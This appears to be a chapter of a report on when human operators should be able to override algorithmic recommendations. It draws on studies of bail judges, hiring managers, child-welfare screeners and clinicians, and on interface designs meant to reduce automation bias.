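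The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (May 2026) reset the deadlines for deciding whether the case can go ahead as a class action. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a later account in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes mostly routine filings since then and no certified class. STAT's report of the target is based on internal documents, but no court has ruled on whether the company used the target to punish staff.

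### Deadlines and fines

Managers may hope that pressure will make people careful. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested this with 302 people recruited online. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, saw advice from an AI system that was wrong half the time, and could then change their answer. They earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer. In one condition they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, and in another they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus.

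The fine did not make people better at resisting wrong advice. Participants who faced the fine kept a correct first answer somewhat less often, both when the AI gave no explanation and when it gave one written by a language model. The time limit most harmed the performance of people who saw the written explanations, making them worse at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Participants rushed even though they had enough time, taking about 20 seconds per review with the limit and 30 without it.

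Judging hotel reviews is a poor substitute for making decisions about patients, and people do little better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so participants had little expertise to set against the advice. The effects also varied with the type of explanation. Still, the fine was the same for errors made with and against the advice, and there was no sign that it produced the independence a manager might hope for. At work, the penalty is often heavier for errors made against the advice, which gives staff a further reason to agree with it.

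### When advice changes the cost of a mistake

Filling in an override form takes the same effort whether the override is right or wrong, but people are mostly blamed for overrides that turn out badly. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this difference in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, any error does some harm, but the decision-maker suffers an extra personal loss if he made the error by going against the recommendation.

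Let Δ stand for the extra loss, and keep the earlier symbols: p is the chance that the advice is wrong, L1 the harm from following wrong advice and L0 the harm from rejecting right advice. If the operator minds the harm as much as if it had happened to him, he overrides only when

p > (L0 + Δ) / (L0 + L1 + Δ).

If both harms are 100, the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.67 when Δ is 100, and to 0.8 when Δ is 300. The recommendation gives him information, which changes p, and makes one kind of mistake worse for him, which changes the threshold.

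Δ does not deter an operator who is certain that the advice is wrong, though having to fill in a long form still could. Blame has most effect when the operator is unsure, so it can discourage overrides in borderline cases even in a hospital where staff readily reject absurd recommendations.

McLaughlin and Spiess give an example in which a judge and an algorithm each see half of the evidence about a defendant. Each half is a random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant will offend or fail to appear in court if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends release if its number is 0.5 or less. The judge sees his own number and the recommendation.

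Suppose that wrongly jailing and wrongly releasing someone are equally harmful, and that the judge gets the same extra blame for either error if he made it by overriding the advice. The share of wrong decisions is then as follows.

| Situation | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Judge without a recommendation | 25% |
| Recommendation, no extra blame | 12.5% |
| Extra blame equal to the harm | 13.9% |
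| Extra blame eight times the harm | 20.5% |
| Judge never deviates | 25% |

Moderate blame reduces the benefit only slightly here. But a judge who never deviates from the recommendation does no better than one without an algorithm, because the court is again using only half of the evidence. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that in some settings a recommendation can make decisions worse than having none.

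One proposed remedy is for the designer to issue the recommendation that attracts blame less often. Another is to let the algorithm answer "don't know" in close cases, so there is no advice to deviate from. This gives up some information, and it may be simpler for an employer to reduce the blame. The model also assumes that Δ exists, so it can't show how large Δ is in a real court or hospital.

### Bail decisions in Kentucky

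This effect is hard to measure because software usually gives a prediction and a recommendation at the same time. If judges change their decisions, they may have learned something about the defendant or may feel safer following official advice. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a case in which the prediction came first.

Kentucky officials scored defendants from 0 to 24 points on a checklist that mostly covered criminal history. Judges could hear over the phone whether a defendant's risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring stayed the same.

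If recommendations only inform judges, the law should have had no effect, because judges could already hear the risk level. If recommendations protect judges from blame, release without money bail should have become more common, but only for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

Albright used data on about 131,000 cases to compare these defendants with high-risk ones before and after the law. Their rate of release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, with no similar rise in the high-risk group.

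She then looked at defendants close to the cut-off. After the law, judges received a recommendation for defendants with 13 points but not for those with 14, although their risk was nearly the same. The lower-scoring group was then 12.7 percentage points more likely to get release without money bail. A gap of 6.5 percentage points had existed before the law, because judges were told that one group was "moderate" risk and the other "high". That leaves about 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation, compared with a release rate of 16% among defendants with 14 points.

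The law also made discussion of the risk level compulsory instead of optional, so some judges may have received new information. To estimate how many, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not. The jump there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she estimates the recommendation's effect at 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 30 to 40% for borderline defendants.

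As a further check, she examined people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges had little need for software to identify these defendants as low-risk, but the rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

This is strong evidence that a recommendation can influence decisions without adding information, but weaker evidence about blame, which Albright did not measure. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". But judges may also have felt a duty to follow the legislature's wishes, or disliked having to give a reason for refusing. Giving a reason took very little effort, since a judge could override by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the officer on the phone. The data also cover less than three months before the law, so the estimate of the earlier gap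 is imprecise.

The judges kept a good deal of independence. Even after the increase, they required money bail in more than half of the cases where the law recommended against it. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that the reform had little or no effect on incarceration rates and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the advice. The increase is compatible with little or no change in incarceration, because some of the people whom judges released without money bail might have been able to pay it anyway.

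Kentucky also shows that protection from blame can be useful. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody can check whether a person in jail would have behaved well outside. Judges therefore have a reason to be too strict, which a recommendation to release can offset, though a recommendation to detain would probably strengthen it.

### What mock jurors blame doctors for

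Fear of blame may be rational, because experiments suggest that courts and the public often treat errors made with the advice differently from errors made against it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked a representative sample of American adults to judge a physician whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the physician had accepted or rejected the recommendation.

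When the system recommended standard care, participants were less inclined to hold the physician liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice in favor of standard care did not similarly protect the physician. So physicians were best protected when they followed advice that matched ordinary practice. This is partly reasonable, because a doctor who departs from both accepted practice and the software has more to explain.

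In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues had mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had flagged the abnormality than if the system had missed it too. When the system had also missed it, they were not clearly less likely to side with the patient than when no AI was used. Telling jurors how often the software makes mistakes tended to reduce the blame on the radiologist.

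In this experiment, the extra blame fell mainly on the radiologist who disagreed with the software. If the software flags many harmless spots, radiologists have to override it often, and each override could look like negligence if the spot turns out to be cancer. Jurors who know that most flags are false alarms can judge an override more fairly.

Neither experiment reproduces a trial, in which jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions on the law and deliberate together. But doctors decide what is safe for them before any court rules. Albright quotes a school therapist on how hard it is to overrule software that has labelled someone high-risk: "and you're just going to let them go?"

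### The moral crumple zone

An operator who follows the advice may also take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how responsibility for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over the automated system involved. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

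One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, and she argues that this drew attention away from how automation had shaped the task they suddenly had to perform.

An override button can put a nurse in the same position. Suppose he has six patients and five minutes to decide on a sepsis alert, and the protocol lets him start treatment but not dismiss the alert. He accepts the alert, and it turns out to be wrong. The software provider can argue that the software only made a suggestion, and the hospital can argue that a licensed professional made the decision. Both statements are true, but the provider and the hospital had more control than the nurse over the conditions that made the error likely.

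Operators can still deserve blame. If the nurse had time, could see the evidence and could refuse without penalty, accepting an obviously wrong alert may be his fault. The California bill addresses the more troubling case by barring developers from arguing that they aren't liable because a worker failed to override the software. Without such a rule, a developer could use an override button in its legal defense even if the button gave the operator little real power.

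### Protecting both choices

Protecting only the people who override can cause its own errors, even though it seems the obvious answer to retaliation. In an extended version of the model, the operator may also face blame for wrongly accepting advice. With both harms at 100, his thresholds are as follows.

| Blame for wrongly accepting | Blame for wrongly overriding | He overrides if p is above |
|---|---|---|
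| 0 | 100 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If a hospital protects only overrides, the nurse may reject an alert that he thinks is 60% likely to be right. The patient's expected harm is 60 if the nurse rejects the alert and 40 if he accepts it, but rejecting it spares the nurse any risk of blame. The California Hospital Association's objection has some merit here, although a rule that keeps the ordinary standard of care would not protect him completely.

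The double bind that Ortega described corresponds to blame for either error. In this example, that blame leaves the threshold at 0.5 and so favours neither choice, but it may still push the nurse to pass every doubtful case to a physician. It can also distort decisions when the harms are unequal. In the earlier example, where missing sepsis did three times as much harm as treating it needlessly, the best threshold was 0.75, but adding 100 units of blame to each error lowers the threshold to about 0.67. The threshold would stay the same only if blame were proportional to harm.

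There is a case for protecting people who follow a recommendation in good faith, as well as those who override one in good faith. Ortega's team planned an amendment that would let employers rely in good faith on what developers told them about a system. A nurse has a similar claim to protection if he reasonably relied on the software and had no practical way to discover its mistake.

Complete immunity would stop the threat of blame from favoring one choice over the other, but it would also remove one reason to check the advice. A hospital can avoid both problems by judging how the operator used the time and evidence he had. If the nurse read the ambulance crew's sheet, examined the woman and made a reasonable decision, he should have the same protection whether he gave the antibiotics or withheld them. If he had time to check but pressed a button without doing so, he should have to explain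 himself, whether he accepted or overrode the advice.

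## When overrides improve decisions and when they make them worse

If a hospital makes alerts easy to refuse and stops punishing nurses for refusing them, nurses will probably refuse more of them. Patients benefit only if most of the extra refusals are right. If the software makes better decisions than a nurse, it seems the nurse should expect a worse result every time he replaces its decision with his own.

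Experiments give this objection some support. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Working together beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

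Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This doesn't show that the gap has grown since the older experiments, because the two estimates' margins of error overlap and the newer estimate shrinks to 0.20 without outliers. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models that are now out of date.

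The comparison with the better of people or software alone is also strict. A hospital often doesn't know in advance whether its nurses or the software would do better, and picking the higher of two measured scores tends to favour whichever was lucky. The averages also cover many ways of working with AI, so they don't isolate the effect of overrides. Still, a deployer with good evidence that its system outperforms its staff should ask what the staff add to its decisions.

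### When a less accurate person can still help

A person can improve on a system that is more accurate than he is. Suppose the software is right in 90 of 100 cases and a nurse working alone would be right in 80. He accepts 90 recommendations and overrides ten. If six of those ten are wrong, he corrects six errors and makes four new ones, leaving eight errors instead of ten. If only three are wrong, the total rises to 14. If he picks the ten at random, about one will be wrong and the total will be about 18.

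So the result depends on how often he is right when he disagrees with the software. If wrongly overriding and wrongly accepting do equal harm, the threshold is 50%, as in the earlier cost model, and it gets harder to reach as the software improves. The table shows how strong his evidence must be for the recommendation to have a 50% chance of being wrong. A figure of 9 means the evidence must be nine times as likely to turn up when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right.

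| Recommendations that are right | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

A vague feeling that something is off might justify overriding the first system but not the last. But the accuracy that matters is that of the particular kind of recommendation. A useful sepsis system can produce many false alarms, as TREWS seems to. A nurse needs much less evidence to reject one of its alerts than to reject advice that is right 99% of the time.

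### Hiring managers who overruled a test

Field studies can test whether operators meet this standard in practice. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they preferred. The study measured success mainly by how long workers stayed, because the firms spent weeks training them and half left within about 99 days.

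The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed 6 to 7% less time. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations one standard deviation above average.

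If managers had made exceptions only when an interview revealed something useful, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. These managers might have accepted less loyal workers to get faster ones, but Hoffman and colleagues found no sign of this in the firms that measured output per hour.

However, the data didn't include job offers. If every green applicant turned down the job and the manager then hired a yellow one, this counted as an exception even though she had followed the test. Comparing managers over many rounds of hiring reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The result also doesn't mean that firms should ban exceptions. A manager who made five good exceptions and 15 bad ones would have worse results than one who made only the five good ones, but a ban would also lose the five good hires.

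A further check covered applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. These applicants stayed about 12 to 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired first, but that estimate is imprecise. Nobody knows how long the applicants who were never hired would have stayed.

### Bail judges and the missing outcomes

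Missing outcomes are an even bigger problem in bail decisions because, as in Kentucky, nobody can see how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) presents a way to estimate these outcomes. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The judges saw risk scores and a recommendation, and they overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

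The court assigned cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. A very lenient judge releases almost everyone below a given risk score, including people a stricter judge would have jailed. The researchers used the differences between judges to estimate how often defendants below each score would miss court or be arrested again if judges released them all. Then they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated how the 80% with the lowest scores would have behaved.

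An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' decisions raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release.

The comparison with random choice is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. Among people whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, and an estimated 14.7% would have done so if everyone had been released. That suggests the judges were jailing people who were slightly safer than average, but the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. The estimates also depend heavily on the random assignment. Without it, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0 to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

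The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. With a standard error of about six percentage points, the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. These judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar experience, but they were less likely to be former police officers. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, none of which the algorithm considered. The less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. They also tended to jail more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

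These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything that wasn't in the report. A nurse who examines a patient has a better chance, so the 90% figure shouldn't be applied to hospitals. But the hiring managers could interview applicants, and those who relied most on their own judgement still did worse. Extra information helps only if it is relevant and the operator gives it the right weight.

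### Screeners who caught faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool introduced in 2016 gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or above, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

For more than a year, a fault fed some wrong data into the tool, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

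Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, but only about 30% of the others. Overriding a warning that an investigation was mandatory required a supervisor's approval, but workers still did so for 43% of the reports that shouldn't have had the warning, compared with 34% of all reports that had it.

The investigations suggest that the workers were often right. Among investigated reports scored 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. This only partly confirms the workers' decisions, because opening a case was another employee's judgement and the figures leave out every family the agency didn't investigate.

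De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could hear the call and look up the original records, which were correct even when the score wasn't. The workers had also made these decisions before the tool existed. People hired later might be less able to spot a wrong score.

This is good evidence that people can catch faulty data, but not that they would do better than a tool with correct data, because the researchers judged the workers largely by how closely they matched the corrected score. The workers were also worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. A study of sentencing in Maryland that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite found roughly the reverse. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh but were more likely to accept mistakenly light ones for violent offences. Operators may mostly catch the errors that conflict with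 what they already wanted to do.

### New and old car parts

Overrides by the same people can improve some decisions and harm others. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining products.

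This is probably because a new part has little sales history for the tool to learn from, while a merchant may know which cars it fits and how many of them are on the road. For a part with ten years of steady sales, the tool has plenty of data, and the merchant's hunch mostly adds noise. A retailer that looked only at the overall figure might ban overrides and lose money on its newest products.

### Aims that the algorithm leaves out

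An override can look like a mistake because the operator had a different goal from the one being measured. A hiring manager may choose someone who will leave sooner but trains new colleagues well, a benefit that neither tenure nor output per hour would capture. In Allegheny County, the tool predicts risk, but workers also have to consider what the caller said, whether the agency recently investigated the family and how many investigators are free.

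Bail is a cleaner test because the law in that city lets judges consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. But judges may have cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with different definitions and with an estimate of each offence's cost to society. About nine in ten judges still did worse than the algorithm.

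Holding the release rate fixed also matters, because otherwise evaluators would mistake a disagreement about acceptable risk for poor judgement. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 80% of defendants, but a judge wants to release 90%. If she follows its ranking and releases the next 10% as well, she overrides many recommendations, but her predictions are no worse. More people will miss court than under the algorithm's recommendations because she jails fewer people.

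It is better for an employer and its operators to agree in advance on which aims count when judging an override. Just asking operators for their aims afterwards can't settle whether an override was good, since they can defend almost any bad one as serving some unmeasured purpose.

### Whether overrides widen racial gaps

Discretion can create a racial gap even when the recommendations have none. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 80 of 100 Black defendants and 80 of 100 white defendants, and judges override 15% of those recommendations for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants. They then release 68 Black and 72 white defendants. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that Albright's work on Kentucky bail found that judges overrode low-risk and moderate-risk assessments more often for Black defendants.

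In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be arrested. About a third of judges produced smaller gaps between the two groups than the algorithm did. The judges who predicted better also tended to be fairer, so the less accurate judges in this city weren't trading accuracy for fairness.

The child-welfare evidence is more favourable to human decision-makers. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that Allegheny workers' decisions were less racially unequal than the tool's scores. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) found that introducing the same tool reduced racial disparities in investigations, opened cases and removals from home.

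One of these findings seems to credit the workers and the other the tool because they make different comparisons. The first compares workers who have the tool with the tool alone, and the second compares workers who have the tool with workers who don't. Both findings can be true if workers and the tool make different errors that partly cancel out. De-Arteaga and colleagues found only small changes by race after the tool was introduced, and these were toward a narrower gap.

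A smaller racial gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, because an agency could equalise investigation rates by investigating more white families without cause. The bail comparison is more informative because it compares how people who pose the same risk are treated, although any bias in who gets arrested would distort it. Overrides don't always widen racial gaps, so a deployer has to check the effect of its own overrides.

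### What remains as models improve

Better models weaken the case for overrides that rely on general judgement. If a nurse and the software read the same notes and the software interprets them more accurately, the nurse's disagreement usually means he has missed something. Better models do less to weaken other reasons for keeping overrides.

Overrides can improve decisions when staff have information the system lacks, however capable the model is. Suppose a sepsis system is right 99% of the time overall, but only half the time for the one patient in 200 who has had a lot of salbutamol that is recorded only on the ambulance crew's paper sheet. These patients account for a quarter of the system's errors. A nurse who knows about the salbutamol should start from a 50% chance that the advice is wrong, whatever the system's overall record. Sending ambulance records electronically would reduce the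 nurse's advantage and also help patients whose nurse never saw the sheet.

Software that is very good on average can, on rare occasions, make absurd errors. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions automatic pricing that set a textbook's price at $23 million, and another failure that listed thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Even a merchant who is bad at choosing between £19 and £20 can see that these prices are wrong.

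But this is a stronger reason to let people stop the system than to let them adjust every price. If an algorithm earns a shop an extra $1,000 a day but loses $500,000 on one bad day each year, the shop is $135,000 a year worse off. An automatic limit on price changes could prevent most of that loss without human review.

A model trained on past cases can go wrong when conditions change, such as when a new disease or product appears. People may notice first, as nurses in Michigan did when COVID-19 patients set off too many sepsis alerts, but they don't always respond. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a tool that advised US immigration officers on whom to detain. In June 2017 it stopped recommending release. Officers became only slightly more likely to override its advice to detain, even though it now gave that advice much more often, and supervisors reversed more of the releases officers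 chose. Bail judges made the opposite mistake when they reacted to a violent crime by someone other than the defendant, treating a single event as if the risk had changed.

Greater accuracy can't settle how many innocent people it is acceptable to jail to prevent one crime. The bail judges' release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%, so a defendant's freedom depended partly on who was on duty. Instead of leaving the acceptable level of risk to each judge, a legislature or court can set it once, in public, and apply it to everyone. But if a patient understands the risk and refuses antibiotics, the nurse should override the recommendation even if the software is certainly right about the infection, because that choice depends on the patient's own values.

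People affected by a decision need someone who can explain and correct it, which is a reason to give a person real authority. But public pressure doesn't necessarily improve that person's decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Rates of missed court dates and new arrests barely changed, and the judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards. An appeal to someone with time to examine the case may provide more accountability than a hurried approval at the start.

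### How much discretion to give

Operators should have wide discretion where they regularly learn relevant facts that the system doesn't have and have time to check them, as the nurse at the bedside and the merchant with a new product do. They should be able to override without anyone's permission, and the deployer should follow up on what happened. Wide discretion also makes sense for a new system, or one in a new setting, because a good record elsewhere is weak evidence of how it will perform on these patients or products.

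The power to override should be narrow where operators mostly see what the system sees and good local evidence shows that the system predicts better than they do. The bail judges reading a short report are the clearest example. A court could ask them to override the score only when it leaves out a specific fact or relies on wrong data. RealPage had a similar rule, but it placed a burden only on refusing recommendations. Faulty data must always count as a valid reason to override, or workers like those in Allegheny County would have to act on scores they knew were wrong.

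A simple cap on the number of overrides is riskier, because an operator may use up the week's allowance and then be unable to correct a more obvious error.

Setting discretion by type of case is more practical than giving more of it to people with good records. The car-parts retailer, for example, could let merchants override recommendations for growing products but not for mature ones. Among the bail judges, performance in the first half of their cases predicted performance in the second. But even with about 610 cases per judge on average, Angelova and colleagues considered most individual estimates too imprecise to classify each judge reliably. A hospital would have far fewer comparable cases for each nurse.

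People don't need the power to override individual recommendations when they add no information, mistakes are small and easy to reverse, and a fair test has shown that overrides make results worse. Restocking an ordinary car part may qualify. Requiring a merchant to approve each order takes time and lets the company blame the merchant for mistakes. Someone must still be able to stop the system, and customers need a way to get errors corrected. Decisions to jail a person or take a child from a family don't qualify, because the harm is severe and hard to undo, and better average results do little to help someone whose file contains another person's criminal record.

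Any of these arrangements can go out of date. If a rival manufacturer closes, demand for a part that has sold steadily for ten years becomes hard to predict again, and the merchant may hear about the closure weeks before it shows up in the sales figures.

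## Interface designs that help people catch wrong advice

Giving nurses wide discretion over sepsis alerts helps patients only if the nurses can tell wrong alerts from right ones. Designers have tried to help users do this by changing when advice appears, what comes with it, and what users must do before accepting it. Most of the experiments below tested members of the public on artificial tasks, so they are a better guide to the direction of an effect in a hospital than to its size.

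### Deciding before the advice appears

A screen can ask the operator for an answer before it shows the software's. For example, if a nurse enters "asthma, salbutamol" to explain a woman's racing heart before he sees the software's alert, the alert cannot influence his first judgment. If the alert then conflicts with his answer, he has a reason to look again.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design and two others. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button or wait 30 seconds before they saw the suggestion. Researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions because they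 interrupt quick acceptance and push people to think.

| What participants saw | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion and explanation with cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient despite wrong advice, but people who had no advice still did much better. Forcing also brought no significant gain overall. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the other three quarters from about 72% to 67%. This five-point loss on the right suggestions, which were three times as common, roughly cancelled the 19-point gain on the wrong ones. Forcing is worthwhile when following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting good advice, but in sepsis treatment,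 rejecting good advice usually does more harm.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making people decide first over making them wait 30 seconds. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they resisted wrong advice best in the conditions they liked least. People who enjoy demanding thinking followed the wrong suggestion 57% of the time with forcing and 77% without it. Everyone else followed it 37% of the time with forcing and 50% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

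Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites work in which forcing may have worsened automation bias.

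Deciding first also works only if the operator knows something useful. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 192 people answered hard two-choice questions on law, medicine and an invented language before they consulted a language model. Their first answers were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. After talking to the model they reached 71%, while the model alone scored 75%. The nurse is in a better position than these participants because he has talked to the ambulance crew.

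A first judgement can also entrench a mistake. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists were more willing to accept AI recommendations that matched their own judgement. If the nurse and the software make the same mistake, their agreement will make him more confident in it. His first judgement may not stay independent, either. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its errors after they stopped using it. After a thousand alerts, the nurse may enter "sepsis" because he has learned what the software usually recommends.

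### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation can expose a bad reason, but it can also make bad advice look well founded. In the meal experiment, every suggestion came with an explanation, yet without forcing only 8% of people found the right ingredient when the suggestion was wrong. *Who Does What?* also cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

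In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest that results conflict because whether explanations help depends on whether they reduce the effort of engaging with the task. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary of the paper's five studies, which had 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone. The cost model predicts this, since people skip checks that take more effort than they seem to be worth.

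The sepsis alert's explanation, "raised lactate and fast heart rate", is accurate, but it doesn't help the nurse decide because salbutamol would explain both signs equally well. The message "no record of drugs given before arrival" is more useful because it prompts him to check a paper sheet, which he can read in seconds.

Partial explanations are meant to keep people engaged by leaving part of the explanation for them to work out. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest route through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more, probably because a complete route or correction is easier to check than a partial one.

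### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Even a long check can fail if the operator has already seen the software's answer. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For every question, participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

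The list did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Another ten people who did the research without any AI answer also scored 73%, although that group is too small for a close comparison. Experts judged that only about 40% of the points on the lists were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

The online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, despite a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in the answer. The nurse could make the same mistake by looking up whether sepsis raises lactate. Sepsis does raise it, but so does salbutamol, so confirming this shouldn't change his mind.

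A fact that would differ between two diagnoses is more useful for choosing between them than one that fits both. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* recommends that operators name at least one plausible alternative before they see the advice, then ask what evidence would distinguish that alternative from the software's answer. The recommendation comes from a theoretical framework, not an experiment.

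### Stated uncertainty

A confidence figure can help an operator decide which recommendations to check. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and ten are wrong. It shows 95% confidence on 80 of them, of which four are wrong, and 70% on the other 20, of which six are wrong. An operator who checks only the 20 lower-confidence recommendations could catch up to six of the ten errors.

Showing the AI's confidence helps only if the system is wrong about as often as that confidence implies, and if people act on the figure. In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure did no better than people who saw only the explanation.

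A confidence figure also can't account for information the software never received, such as the salbutamol doses. A note that the ambulance record is missing would help the nurse more than a precise percentage.

### Evidence for several options

Cognitive forcing delays a recommendation or makes people work for it, but the information they get still explains the machine's choice. Miller (2023) makes this criticism in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* and proposes supporting people's own reasoning about the possible answers instead. The nurse's screen would then list the evidence for and against both sepsis and asthma treated with salbutamol.

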